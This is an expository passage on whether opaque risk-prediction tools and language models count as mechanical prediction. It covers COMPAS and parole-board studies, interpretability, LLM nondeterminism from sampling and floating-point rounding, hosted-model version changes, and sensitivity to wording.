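Secrecy would be easier to defend if the hidden formula were unusually accurate. In *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, Dressel and Farid (2018) compared COMPAS with untrained people and with very simple formulas. They recruited 400 people online and showed each one 50 short descriptions of real defendants from Broward County, Florida, giving sex, age, current charge and earlier offenses. The participants predicted whether each defendant would commit another crime within two years. They were right 62 percent of the time on average, compared with 65 percent for COMPAS. Since 48 percent of the defendants were rearrested, answering "no" every time would have scored 52 percent. IEEE Spectrum's *Court Software No Better Than Mechanical Turk at Predicting Repeat Crime* gives 67 percent for the participants' pooled answers, an improvement like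 the one Goldberg got by averaging his psychologists' judgments.

Dressel and Farid also fitted a logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum into a probability. It was right 66.6 percent of the time when given the same seven facts as the participants, according to Chicago Policy Review's *Can an Algorithm Identify Repeat Offenders?*. A version with only two facts, age and number of previous convictions, performed almost identically to COMPAS. Abrahamson had already cited a 2014 study by Zhang and colleagues in which four facts (sex, age, age at first arrest and number of earlier arrests) did as well as COMPAS.

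The comparison slightly favors the simple formulas, because Dressel and Farid fitted theirs to Broward County defendants and Northpointe did not fit COMPAS to them. Two methods that are each right 65 percent of the time could disagree about as many as 70 percent of defendants, if they never made a mistake about the same person. Equal accuracy therefore doesn't mean that COMPAS is equivalent to a two-fact formula, and Loomis couldn't have used the simple formula to learn why COMPAS rated him as high risk. But a court could have used the simple formula instead of COMPAS, and Loomis could have worked out his own score by hand.

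### A model too large to read

A formula can also be unreadable even when nobody is hiding it. Laqueur and Copus (2022), in *An Algorithmic Assessment of Parole Decisions*, built a model of this kind to evaluate the New York State Parole Board. They trained it on 4,168 men the board released between 2012 and 2015, using 91 variables covering age, race, sentence, prison, time served and criminal record. It predicted any arrest and arrest for a violent felony within three years of release.

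The model is an ensemble that combines the predictions of several methods. Two of them use decision trees, which sort people through a series of yes-or-no questions. The first question might be whether a man has more than five earlier arrests, and the next whether he is under 30. His answers place him in a group of past parolees with the same answers. The first method, a random forest, grows 1,000 trees. It chooses each question from a random selection of the variables, so the trees differ, and a man's score is the share of trees that predict an arrest. The second, called BART, adds up the results of 50 smaller trees. The third, LASSO, is a regression that shrinks its weights and sets the least useful ones to zero. Laqueur and Copus also included a baseline that predicts the average for everyone.

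To weight the methods, they divided the men into ten groups, fitted each method to nine groups and predicted outcomes in the tenth, repeating this until every group had been held out once. They then chose the weights that brought the combined predictions closest to the actual outcomes. For predicting any arrest, the forest received a weight of .46, LASSO .34, BART .20 and the baseline zero. If the three methods predict risks of 40, 30 and 35 percent for a man, the ensemble's prediction is .46 × 40 + .34 × 30 + .20 × 35, or 35.6 percent. Finally, they adjusted the predictions by about three percentage points on average to bring them closer to observed arrest rates.

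A clerk could do that last sum in a minute, but would first have to follow a man through all 1,000 trees of the forest. At 15 questions per tree and one second per question, this would take a little over four hours. She could easily read any single tree, but she could not hold 1,000 of them in her head and say how much the man's age had mattered. The random selection happens only while the computer builds the forest. Once built, the trees stay fixed and give the same man the same score every time, unlike a language model that draws its answer at random.

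The ensemble ranked men fairly well. Given one man who was later arrested and one who was not, it assigned the arrested man the higher risk 79 percent of the time. The figure for violent felonies was 72 percent, and guessing would give 50. The board's decisions were only weakly related to these predictions. It released about 20 percent of the men who came before it, and a third of those it released in 2015 were arrested again within three years. Laqueur and Copus estimate that the board could have released the same number of men with an arrest rate of 10 percent by choosing those with the lowest predicted risk.

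That estimate depends on men whom the board kept in prison, and nobody can observe how they would have behaved on parole. The board may have seen danger signs that were missing from the data. To check, Laqueur and Copus looked at 6,784 men who were denied parole and later left prison when their sentences ended. The model had predicted that 9 percent would be arrested for a violent felony, and 11.7 percent were. So they repeated their calculations assuming that every man denied parole was twice as risky as predicted. Even then, the board could have more than doubled its release rate, to 49 percent, without more arrests. The board may have been punishing serious crimes rather than misjudging risk. About 1 percent of men convicted of second-degree murder were arrested for violence after release, compared with almost 12 percent of those convicted of third-degree burglary.

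Laqueur and Copus do not propose using their model to decide parole. In the 1970s, the ratings given by the Pennsylvania parole board's interviewers were nearly useless. The board later did use machine-learning forecasts to inform its decisions, according to *An Impact Assessment of Machine Learning Risk Forecasts on Parole Board Decisions* (2017).

The trees added little accuracy. Laqueur and Copus measured error by squaring the gap between each predicted probability and the outcome (1 for an arrest, 0 for none) and averaging the squares. For any arrest, the baseline's error was .2156, the ensemble's .1679 and LASSO's alone .1707. LASSO, which is only a weighted sum, therefore achieved 94 percent of the ensemble's improvement over the baseline. For violent arrests, its error matched the ensemble's to four decimal places. Grove and Meehl had similarly found in the older studies that formulas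 in which one fact changes the effect of another outperformed plain sums by only about two percentage points, once they left out one very large study by Goldberg.

### Three meanings of "explicit"

COMPAS and the ensemble both lack an explicit rule in the ordinary sense, but for different reasons. A rule can be explicit because its makers have published it, someone can carry it out step by step, or the person applying it can understand how each fact affects the result.

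| Method | Published | Executable step by step | Intelligible to the person applying it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clerk's regression equation | Yes | Yes, by hand | Yes |
| COMPAS | No | Yes, but only with Northpointe's program | No; a judge sees only the scores |
| A large ensemble of decision trees | Possible, as a computer file | Yes, in practice by computer | No |

Northpointe could change the first entry for COMPAS by releasing the formula, and the last entry might change too. According to the company's guide, the risk scores rest largely on criminal history, so the formula may be quite simple. Publishing the ensemble would let other researchers run it and look for errors, but wouldn't make it easier to understand.

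None of the classic definitions requires a rule to be intelligible. Meehl's clerk only had to follow instructions. A clerk applying the Goldberg rule can subtract the hysteria score without knowing what hysteria is or why it counts against a diagnosis of psychosis. Grove, Zald and colleagues required a procedure to be well specified and reproducible, which a saved forest is. Most of these psychologists had short formulas in mind, but Grove and Meehl deliberately included artificial intelligence and pattern recognition in their list of mechanical techniques, alongside applying a fixed cutoff to a single test score. Their case for mechanical prediction rested on its accuracy rather than on whether anyone could read the rule.

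The ensemble is therefore mechanical, and it is also actuarial because Laqueur and Copus fitted it to recorded arrests. COMPAS is more debatable because it is specified only for those who have the program, and a strict reader could say that a procedure outsiders cannot inspect is not specified. Publishing the formula would remove that objection, however complicated it is.

### Rudin's case for readable models

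Showing that a method is mechanical does not settle whether a court should use it. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Rudin (2018) argues that people making high-stakes decisions should use models that are interpretable from the start. She particularly objects to keeping a black box (a model nobody can read) and adding a separate method to explain it, which she thinks perpetuates bad practice and could do catastrophic harm.

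Her distinction matters for the formulas described earlier that copy a judge. Suppose a researcher imitates a black box with a short formula, and the two agree on 90 percent of defendants. If a court uses the formula to make its predictions, every defendant can see the rule that applied to him. If the court keeps the black box and uses the formula only to explain its predictions, one defendant in ten gets an explanation that doesn't match the black box's prediction, and he has no way of knowing it.

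The results from Broward County and New York support Rudin, since in both places a weighted sum did about as well as the opaque method. A readable rule also makes ordinary mistakes easier to find. If Loomis had been scored on a points table, he could have checked in seconds whether an extra arrest, counted by mistake, had moved him into a higher category.

The best reply is that courts often choose between an opaque model and an opaque person. The Wisconsin Supreme Court observed that officials had often relied on a judge's intuition for questions such as how long to supervise someone. Intuition can do badly when conditions are less favorable than in Dressel and Farid's experiment, where participants saw a handful of relevant facts and learned after each answer whether they were right. Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, repeated the experiment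 and got much the same result, but the algorithms did better than people in three other sets of cases. In one of these, participants got ten more facts about each offender and no feedback. The half of the offenders they rated riskiest included 58 percent of those who went back to prison, little better than the 50 percent expected by chance. For an established risk checklist, the figure was 74 percent. The participants were laypeople, so judges might do better, but Laqueur and Copus's results for the New York board offer little reassurance.

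This reply justifies using an opaque model instead of unaided judgment, but not instead of a readable formula that predicts equally well. The best performer in that comparison was a logistic regression that Lin and colleagues fitted themselves, which reached 80 percent. The case for an opaque model is stronger when it can use information that a short formula cannot, such as the transcript of a parole hearing. Its supporters would still have to show that the extra information improved its predictions, and Rudin thinks interpretable models could replace black boxes even for some tasks involving images.

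An opaque predictor can still be mechanical, though its opacity can be a good reason not to use it. Opacity makes errors harder to find and decisions harder to contest, and a court may reasonably refuse to accept these drawbacks without a gain in accuracy. Even if nobody can write out a language model's rule, that alone does not make its predictions clinical judgment.

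## The same prompt sent twice

Most definitions of mechanical prediction require repeatability. Language models often seem to lack it, because asking ChatGPT the same question twice usually produces differently worded answers and sometimes contradictory ones. The weights are frozen, so the difference must come from something else. The cause is easiest to trace in an open-weight model, whose developer has published the weights so that anyone can run a fixed copy on their own machine.

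### From scores to a chosen token

The program that runs a language model converts the scores for the possible next tokens into probabilities with a formula that includes the temperature, T:

probability of a token = e^(its score / T) ÷ the sum of e^(score / T) over all tokens

Suppose the prompt asks whether a man will be rearrested, "no" has a score of 2, "yes" has a score of 1, and every other token scores too low to matter. At a temperature of 1, "no" gets e² / (e² + e), where e is about 2.718. That is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or 73 percent, and "yes" gets 27 percent. At 0.5, dividing by the temperature doubles both scores, and the split becomes 88 to 12. At 2, it is 62 to 38. Division by zero is undefined, so programs treat a temperature of zero as an instruction to take the token with the highest score.

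At any other temperature the program makes a random draw. Computers usually produce random numbers with a formula that starts from a number called a seed and generates a long sequence with no obvious pattern. Suppose the first number between 0 and 1 from seed 17 is 0.41. A simple sampler that assigns the range from 0 to 0.73 to "no" and the rest to "yes" would pick "no", and would do so again whenever someone repeated the run with seed 17. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, treat sampling as a deterministic function of the scores and the state of the sampler. The clerk who rolled a die for each applicant could also have made her decisions repeatable by writing down her rolls.

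A sampled answer is thus a fixed function of the weights, the prompt, the settings and the seed. If a parole board uses the same seed for every file, two men with identical files get the same prediction, as Recht's definition requires. If the board picks a new seed for each file and records it, it can reproduce any past prediction, but two men with identical files may get different predictions.

Using one seed throughout makes the answers repeatable but doesn't make them sensible. With the simple sampler and a one-token answer, the draw of 0.41 applies to every file, so each man whose "no" has a probability above 41 percent gets a "no". Another seed might have set the cutoff at 87 percent, and the board would have had no better reason to choose that seed.

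Recording the probability of an answer avoids the problem. For a longer answer, this means multiplying the probability of each word given the prompt and the words before it. If "high" has a probability of 0.5 after the prompt, and "risk" has a probability of 0.9 after "high", the answer "high risk" has a probability of 0.45. If the model reasons before answering, however, the board can only estimate the probability, by running the file repeatedly.

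### Why temperature zero is not enough

A temperature of zero removes the random draw, but the output can still vary because computers round.

Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, then loses the second 4 the same way. If it adds 4 + 4 first, the total is 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. Many language models run in a number format called BF16, which is hardly more precise than this. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. In BF16, the result is 1 in one order and about 1.008 in another. In FP32, which has twice as many bits, the order doesn't change this sum.

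Adding the same numbers in the same order always produces the same rounding errors. But language model software groups requests from different users into batches, and the chips (GPUs, or graphics processing units) divide long sums among many small processors. The fastest way to divide a sum depends on the size of the batch, so the numbers for a file that the board submits at noon, when the service is busy, may be added in a different order than if the board submitted the same file at midnight.

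This explanation comes from *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025 by the American AI company Thinking Machines Lab. Its researchers gave the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, 1,000 times at temperature zero, generating 1,000 tokens each time. They got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the words "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". The researchers then switched to "batch-invariant" routines, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, for the three operations that involve long sums. With this change, all 1,000 answers were identical.

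Researchers disagree about what causes the differences. Yuan and colleagues attribute them to parallel processing, in which the order of additions depends on how the chip schedules simultaneous operations. Thinking Machines Lab quotes this explanation and disputes it. Its researchers multiplied the same two tables of numbers on a GPU 1,000 times and got exactly the same result each time, so the chip was not adding in a random order. They argue that a server will repeat its output exactly if it receives exactly the same set of requests, and that a single user sees variation because the set includes other people's requests. The experiment supports their view, because a fix that dealt only with batch size removed all the variation in the test.

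Yuan and colleagues measured how far such small errors can spread. They ran four open-weight models of 7 or 8 billion weights at temperature zero in 12 configurations, combining two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. One of the models, a version of DeepSeek-R1, generates long reasoning before it answers. More than 90 percent of its answers to a set of mathematics problems diverged at some point between configurations in BF16, compared with 2.2 percent in FP32. On a harder test of 30 competition problems, its accuracy across the 12 configurations had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points, or nearly three problems, in BF16 but didn't change in FP32. Two models that answered without long reasoning varied by about 2 points in BF16.

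Rounding errors are tiny, so they can change the chosen token only when two tokens are almost tied. In an example from the study, one run gave "know" a probability of 49.75 percent and "have" 43.91 percent, while another gave "have" 46.65 percent and "know" 46.64 percent. After a switch like this, the two answers may never match again. This is the main difference from a regression equation, where two computers may disagree about the fifteenth decimal of a prediction but the error stays that small.

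For a parole board, the risk that two runs give different predictions therefore depends on whether the model reasons before it answers. If its first token is "yes" or "no", rounding can reverse the prediction only for a prisoner for whom those two tokens are nearly equally probable. If the model generates 5,000 tokens of reasoning first, it will reach many points where the top two tokens are nearly tied, and the runs can diverge at any of them. They may still reach the same prediction, just as the switch from "Queens, New York" to "New York City" did not change where the model said Feynman was born.

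### Repairs and their price

Engineers know how to remove most of this variation, but the fixes slow the models down. In Thinking Machines Lab's test, a smaller Qwen model on one GPU took 26 seconds to produce 1,000 short texts with ordinary software, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version and 42 seconds after an improvement. Using FP32 doubles both memory and running time, according to Yuan and colleagues. They propose storing the weights in 16 bits and calculating in 32, which kept divergence below 3.4 percent and used 34 percent less memory than full FP32.

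One user's request for deterministic output can also slow down other users' requests. *LLM-42* (2026), which proposes a fix with less overhead, reports that a single such request forced a whole batch through the slower routines and cut its speed by 56 percent. This may be why companies, according to the paper, mostly use deterministic running for debugging and verification rather than ordinary service. Later methods are faster. *CoRun* (2026) keeps the ordinary fast routines and instead controls the size and shape of the batches they receive, which made it 15 to 324 percent faster than the batch-invariant approach.

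Some of the repairs are also incomplete. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, a widely used program for running models, adopted Thinking Machines Lab's method as a "deterministic mode". Another program, vLLM, has a similar mode. Qin and colleagues tested both with two small open-weight models, varying the batch size, whether the software read a prompt in one piece or several, and whether it reused stored work from an earlier request. Three of the four setups gave exactly the same scores every time with Meta's Llama 3.1, but all four produced some mismatches with Google's Gemma 3 under every kind of variation. Their own program, Vosti, passed all 5,488 comparisons across seven models. They also proved mathematically that its scheduling and storage of earlier work cannot alter the scores, given certain assumptions about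 the hardware and supporting software.

This test is stricter than a parole board needs, because Qin and colleagues counted a mismatch whenever any bit of any score differed, even if the model would have produced the same word. They also held the hardware fixed. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) points out that batch-invariant routines can still give different results on different types of GPU, and offers a method meant to give identical bits on all of them. Until such methods are common, a board that wants exact repetition should keep the chip type and software version fixed along with the weights.

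None of these repairs changes the model's weights. Meehl's clerk could also get different totals from the same numbers if her instructions told her to round after each addition but didn't say what order to add them in. Her supervisor would specify the order, and nobody would conclude that she had been exercising clinical judgment.

### When the provider runs the model

Many boards would find it easier to use a hosted model, which they can reach only through its provider's service. The provider chooses the hardware, the number format and the batches. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values in language models, notes that hosted services don't guarantee identical output. It quotes Anthropic's documentation for the Claude models, according to which "results will not be fully deterministic" even at temperature zero.

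Users of many recent models cannot set the temperature to zero. *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models* (2026) lists the settings that several services accepted in October 2026. OpenAI's service rejected a temperature setting for GPT-6 Astra, and Anthropic's rejected one for Claude Opus 5.5. Google's service accepted a temperature of zero for Gemini 3.8 Flash but ignored it. The setting still worked for Gemma 4, an open-weight model that the researchers ran themselves. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that the setting was also rejected for GPT-5 and Claude Fable 5, so they sampled at their providers' default settings while the other models in the comparison ran at zero.

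A user may not notice that a temperature setting has been refused. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), a study of language models taking a graduate exam, found that OpenAI's own service returned an error when a request for a reasoning model included a temperature. The same request returned no error when sent through OpenRouter, a company that passes prompts on to many providers. DeepSeek states in its documentation that its reasoning model accepts the setting but that it has no effect. A researcher could therefore report in good faith that a model ran at temperature zero when it did not. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) took a safer approach with GPT-5-mini, which has no temperature setting. The study named an exact dated version of the model and collected repeat answers to measure how much they varied.

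The provider can also change what the model receives. In consumer apps such as ChatGPT, the company places its own instructions ahead of the user's text. Users normally don't see them, and the company can revise them at any time. Some services also choose among several models. When OpenAI introduced GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025, a program called a router sent some prompts to a fast model and others to a slower one that reasoned at length. A board that pasted its files into the app could not be sure that one model had handled them all. Developers can avoid most of this by using the provider's API, an interface for programs, and naming the exact model they want.

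A model may change while its name stays the same. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared the versions of GPT-4 that OpenAI offered in March and June 2023. They asked each version whether 1,000 numbers were prime, telling it to reason step by step. Accuracy fell from 84.0 percent in March to 51.1 percent in June. The June version mostly skipped the reasoning and answered that almost every number was composite, which was correct for half of them. GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 49.6 to 76.2 percent over the same period. In a second task, counting numbers with a certain arithmetical property, 67.6 percent of GPT-4's answers changed between the versions.

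Much of the change in GPT-4's results came from how it followed the instruction to reason, so the tests don't show that it had become worse at mathematics in general. That distinction would matter little to a parole board that had checked the March version against old cases and then received the June version under the same name. The error rates it had measured would be for a version it no longer used. Chen and colleagues could compare the two versions because OpenAI offered each under its own date, and a customer who asks for a dated version avoids this kind of change.

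But the protection lasts only as long as the provider keeps the dated version available. On June 11, 2026, OpenAI gave notice that on December 11 it would shut down GPT-5, including the version dated August 7, 2025, and recommended the newer GPT-6.1 Sol as the replacement. OpenAI (2026) had already announced in January that it would remove GPT-5 from ChatGPT on February 13. The company promises at least six months' notice for its generally available models unless safety or legal reasons require it to act faster. It says some customers may be able to pay for continued access.

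Laqueur and Copus (2026), in *Computational Clinical Judgment*, found that GPT-5 predicted rearrest from parole hearing transcripts better than a machine-learning model fitted to recorded arrests. Once OpenAI shuts GPT-5 down, other researchers won't be able to repeat the study without special access. A parole board that had adopted GPT-5 because of this result would have to switch to a model the study didn't test. By contrast, anyone with the list of factors can still apply Burgess's 1928 tally by hand.

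### How often the answers agree

Several recent studies have measured how closely a model agrees with itself when it judges the same material again. They use different statistics, but on all of them 1 means perfect agreement and values near 0 mean little or no agreement beyond chance.

In some studies, models were very consistent. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* had four models judge how safely chatbots had handled conversations about suicide. Each model's agreement with itself across five runs was between .92 and .98. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* put 150 patients' questions about breathing problems to three models twice. The two answers were clinically consistent for 94.0 percent of the questions with ChatGPT-5.5, 89.3 percent with Gemini 3.5 Flash and 84.7 percent with Grok 4.1. Most inconsistencies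 were less serious than a reversal, but the urgency of the recommended care changed substantially for two, five and eight questions respectively.

At the other extreme, *Rating Roulette* (2025) found poor self-agreement over three runs when models judged other chatbots' answers. Llama 3.1 scored .265 and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 scored .507, while researchers usually look for about .8. Newer and larger models did better at judging summaries, and Qwen 3 came close to .8. Self-agreement therefore depends on the task as well as the model, and a parole board cannot assume that a figure from suicide-risk conversations will apply to its files.

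How consistent a model appears also depends on the statistic. *Test-Retest Reliability of Large Language Models and Their Concordance With Human Experts* had models score medical learners' summaries of fictitious patients five times. The intraclass correlation, which treats a small change in a score as a small disagreement, was at least .88 for every setup. Fleiss' kappa, which counts only exact matches as agreement, ranged from .32 to a perfect 1.00. Each statistic suits a different kind of decision. A board that ranks prisoners by risk can tolerate small changes in scores, but a board that releases everyone scoring below 5 may reverse a decision when a score moves from 4 to 5.

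An overall percentage can also hide where the changes occur. *Artificial intelligence can match domain experts in evidence extraction and critical appraisal* reports a test in which GPT-5 answered eight questions about a research paper 30 times each. Of the 240 answers, 222 were stable, or 92.5 percent. Six questions received the same answer every time, so all 18 unstable answers came from the other two, where they made up 30 percent of the total. If parole files behave the same way, a model will be perfectly consistent about most prisoners but will often change its answer about a few. Those few will tend to be the borderline cases, where the board most wants help.

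None of these studies involved a prediction that later events could prove right or wrong, and self-agreement is no evidence of accuracy. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) measured self-agreement separately from agreement with human raters. Two small models each scored 300 chatbot responses three times, and nine people rated the same responses.

### Averaging several runs

A board that cannot make a model repeat itself can still run each file several times and average the results. The Spearman–Brown formula, which psychologists have used for over a century to work out the benefit of lengthening a test, gives the reliability of an average of k runs when a single run has reliability r:

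reliability of the average = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

If one run has a reliability of 0.64, the average of five runs has a reliability of 5 × 0.64 / (1 + 4 × 0.64) = 3.2 / 3.56, or about 0.90. For a stable policy with a validity of 0.40, averaging five runs would raise the validity of the predictions from 0.32 to about 0.38. Further runs could add only about 0.02.

In *Can LLMs Do Rocket Science?* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro graded 20 solutions to a spacecraft-routing problem five times each. A single grading had a reliability of .748 and the average of five had .937, which is what the formula gives. The example shows how much a few extra runs can improve reliability, but the match isn't independent evidence for the formula, because the paper's statistic for averages contains the same calculation.

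The formula assumes that the errors in different runs are unrelated. This is more plausible for a language model than for a psychologist, who may remember her first opinion of a file. A model's earlier answers don't affect a new run unless someone includes them in the prompt.

How the board combines the runs also matters. If two board members each take the majority of five runs for the man whose file gets a "yes" in 36 percent of runs, they will still disagree 38 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent for single runs. For a man with a "yes" rate of 10 percent, using majorities cuts disagreement from 18 percent to under 2. Majority votes therefore help least with borderline prisoners. The board would do better to record the share of "yes" answers as a risk, though it needs far more than five runs to measure one man's share precisely. With 100 runs, the measured share for the first man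 would typically be within about 5 percentage points of 36 percent.

Setting the temperature to zero, where the service allows it, gives a steady answer with fewer runs than averaging, but it discards information. If a model answers directly, a man with a 36 percent chance of "yes" and a man with a 1 percent chance both get "no" every time. An average over repeated runs would include the first man's occasional "yes." Without it, a parole board gets repeatable answers but can't tell him apart from the safer man. *GYROval* cites a warning from a researcher named Miller that lowering the temperature may reduce random variation only by introducing bias.

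Averaging also cannot remove errors that the model makes every time. In the study of suicide-risk conversations, agreement across repeated runs of each model was .92 or higher, while agreement among the four models was only .78. Averaging a hundred runs of one model would give a very stable result, but the other three models would still differ from it. Averaging across models would be closer to Goldberg's composite of 29 psychologists, although models trained on much the same text may make the same mistakes.

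### The model and the service

Most of the reasons an answer changes come from choices somebody makes when running the model, not from its being a language model.

| Reason the answer changes | With an open-weight model on one's own machine | With a hosted model |
|---|---|---|
| Random draw | Record the seed, or use the probability | Average several runs; few other controls |
| Rounding | Fix the hardware, the software and the order of additions | The provider decides |
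| Hidden instructions or routing | Does not arise | Name the exact model through the API |
| Update | Keep the same copy | Name a dated version |
| Retirement | Keep the same copy | No remedy unless the provider extends access |

The random draw can come after the prediction or during it. When a model answers directly, the draw comes after the prediction is complete. A logistic regression also produces a probability, such as 36 percent, and if a clerk then drew lots to turn it into a yes or no, people would blame the clerk, not the regression. When a model reasons first, the draws are part of the process that produces the prediction. Depending on an early draw, the reasoning may focus on a man's violent youth or on his ten quiet years in prison. Recording the seed makes either line of reasoning repeatable but gives no reason to prefer one over the other. This difficulty does come from how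 these models work, and it remains even when the board runs the model on its own machine.

An open-weight model can meet Grove and Meehl's standard of exact reproducibility, even when it reasons at length, if its operator fixes the software, the hardware and the seed. A hosted model usually can't meet that standard, but it may meet the looser one in Kuncel and colleagues if that standard allows random draws and the provider keeps the same version available and sends every file to it.

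The difference would matter if a prisoner appealed two years later. A board that ran its own model could load the saved weights, enter the original file and seed, and reproduce the prediction for the court. It could then correct a disputed fact and run the file again. A board that used a hosted model might have only the prompt and the answer it received.

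## The same case described in different words

A board that saves its model, settings and seed can reproduce any prediction exactly, provided it enters the same file. But a person wrote that file, and another person would have written it differently. Suppose two officers describe the same prisoner. One writes a paragraph:

"Mr. Adams, 34, has two earlier convictions, both for burglary. He broke prison rules once in the past year, when he refused to leave the exercise yard. He has finished a welding course."

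The other writes notes:

"Finished welding course. Rule violations, past year: 1 (refused to leave exercise yard). Earlier convictions: 2 (burglary, burglary). Age: 34."

A clerk could score either description with a simple points table, invented here for illustration:

| Fact | 0 points | 1 point | 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 40 or over | 25 to 39 | Under 25 |
| Earlier convictions | None | One or two | Three or more |
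| Rule violations in the past year | None | One | Two or more |

Mr. Adams gets one point in each row, so his total is 3 whichever description the clerk reads. The formula doesn't use the officers' wording.

A language model's input is the wording itself, so the paragraph and the notes give it different sequences of tokens to calculate from. Suppose the prompt asks whether he will be rearrested, and the model scores "no" at 2.0 and "yes" at 1.5 when given the paragraph, but 2.0 and 2.1 when given the notes. At a temperature of 1, the probability of "yes" is then 38 percent for the paragraph and 52 percent for the notes. At temperature zero, the model always answers "no" to the paragraph and "yes" to the notes, so its prediction is repeatable but depends on which officer wrote the file.

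Recht's rule that two people with the same data must receive the same prediction is ambiguous for a language model. The model can satisfy the rule if "data" means the exact text, but not if it means the facts the text describes. This ambiguity hardly arises with a regression equation, because someone has already turned the text into numbers.

One reason to expect this sensitivity is that training rewards predicting the next token, and wording helps with that. For example, a sentence full of medical abbreviations usually continues as a clinical note. Ordinary training does not separate the features of a text that bear on rearrest from those that bear only on style.

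### How much the wording matters

Even a prompt's layout can affect a model's accuracy. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) varied only details such as the punctuation after a label, its capitalization and the numbering of the options. They tried ten layouts on each of 53 classification tasks. The median gap in accuracy between the best and worst layouts was 7.5 percentage points, and the gap reached 76 points with Meta's LLaMA-2-13B. For GPT-3.5, the median was 6.4 points and the maximum was 56. The gap persisted with larger models and with more worked examples in the prompt. The researchers could not recommend a best layout, because one that worked well for one model often did not work well for another.

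Those models are now several generations old. More recent studies have reworded the cases themselves. In *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?*, Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o-mini rewrite 200 medical exam questions in ten ways each, for instance by reordering a sentence or replacing clinical terms with everyday ones. They kept a rewrite only if at least two of three other programs classified it and the original as implying each other. Two language models and a licensed clinician then reviewed the remaining rewrites, and the clinician made the final decisions. Of the 2,000 rewrites, 1,761 passed both stages.

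The researchers gave the questions and their rewrites to 16 open-weight models and took whichever answer letter had the highest probability, so no random draw was involved. Depending on the model and the set of questions, 7 to 17 percent of the rewrites changed the answer. For 15 to 37 percent of the questions, at least one wording got a correct answer and another got a wrong one. The second range is higher because each question had about nine rewrites, and a single one could change whether the answer was correct.

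Reframing the question and switching to everyday language tended to change the most answers, while expanding abbreviations usually changed few. The models' confidence poorly predicted which answers were unstable, and medical training did not reliably make answers more stable.

Alkaeed and colleagues used small models, with 1.5 to 8 billion weights, which they had compressed to save memory. Without compression, the share of rewrites that changed Llama 3.1's answer on one question set fell from 7 to 3 percent. A model can also be more stable than others without being accurate. The 15 percent figure, the best in the main test, came from a Qwen model that got only 29 percent of the original questions right, compared with the 20 percent expected from guessing among five options.

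People react to wording too, so the models should be compared with people. *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared five models from 2024 and 2025 with ten physicians. For each patient, the physicians and models judged whether self-care was enough, whether the patient should see a clinician in person, and whether the patient needed a test or referral. GPT-4o rewrote the cases to swap or remove the patient's gender, make the description more emotional, or add hedging and anxiety. No physician saw two versions of the same case. The correct answer was the majority vote of three physicians on the original version.

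On the original cases, GPT-4o was right 91.7 percent of the time and the physicians 90.5 percent. Among cases where the physicians' majority recommendation was the same for the original and the rewrite, the physicians' accuracy was 0.8 percentage points higher on the rewritten versions. The models' accuracy fell by 1.3 points for MedGemma, about 3.5 each for Llama 3.3 and GPT-4o, 13.0 for Qwen2.5 and 14.2 for a version of DeepSeek-R1.

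This comparison favors the physicians, because choosing cases where their majority held steady almost guarantees that they will seem steady. Gourabathina and colleagues had a good reason to restrict the cases this way, since it excluded rewrites that might have changed the medical facts. But they also report that the models were more sensitive than the physicians across the full set of cases, and that GPT-4o lost 10 points there when the description became more emotional. Consistency is one of the main reasons formulas do better than experts, and on this evidence some frozen models are less consistent than experts when the wording changes.

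A physician might reasonably treat a patient's tone as evidence, since a frightened patient may have reason to be. Similarly, if an officer writes in a parole file that Mr. Adams "defied staff" instead of "refused to leave the exercise yard", the officer has added an interpretation, and a reader who reacts to it isn't necessarily making a mistake.

A change in a model's answer is easier to call a mistake when the added material is plainly irrelevant. In *Reliability Auditing for Downstream LLM tasks in Psychiatry*, Panda, Bose and Joshi (2026) asked four models to score the risk of hospitalization for 50 invented psychiatric patients. They described each patient with 15 facts, then added up to 50 more of little or no medical relevance, such as eye color and whether the patient liked chocolate. They also tried four instructions: a neutral one, one requiring formal causal logic, one stressing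 the human consequences, and one telling the model to act as a clinical expert. They averaged five runs each time to reduce the effect of random draws, and measured how far the score moved from its value with the original 15 facts.

GPT-4o mini's scores moved further as the researchers added more irrelevant facts, whichever instruction they used. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the newest of the four models, clearly showed the same pattern under the neutral instruction. Under the expert instruction the evidence was weaker (p = .012) and missed the threshold of about .004 that Panda and colleagues had set to account for running many tests. Gemini 2.5 Flash showed no reliable increase under most of the instructions. A points table passes this test automatically because it ignores any fact it has no row for, including relevant facts like a broken leg as well as irrelevant ones like eye color.

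Better models may answer more consistently when the wording changes. *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models*, a 2026 study of models that read both images and text, used four equivalent prompts written in different styles of clinical documentation. In one setting, the strong models' answers agreed closely across the four prompts, while two weaker models scored .391 and .046 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. In a more complex setting, other models became inconsistent too. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement*, still list sensitivity to prompts among the main unresolved problems in using language models to measure people.

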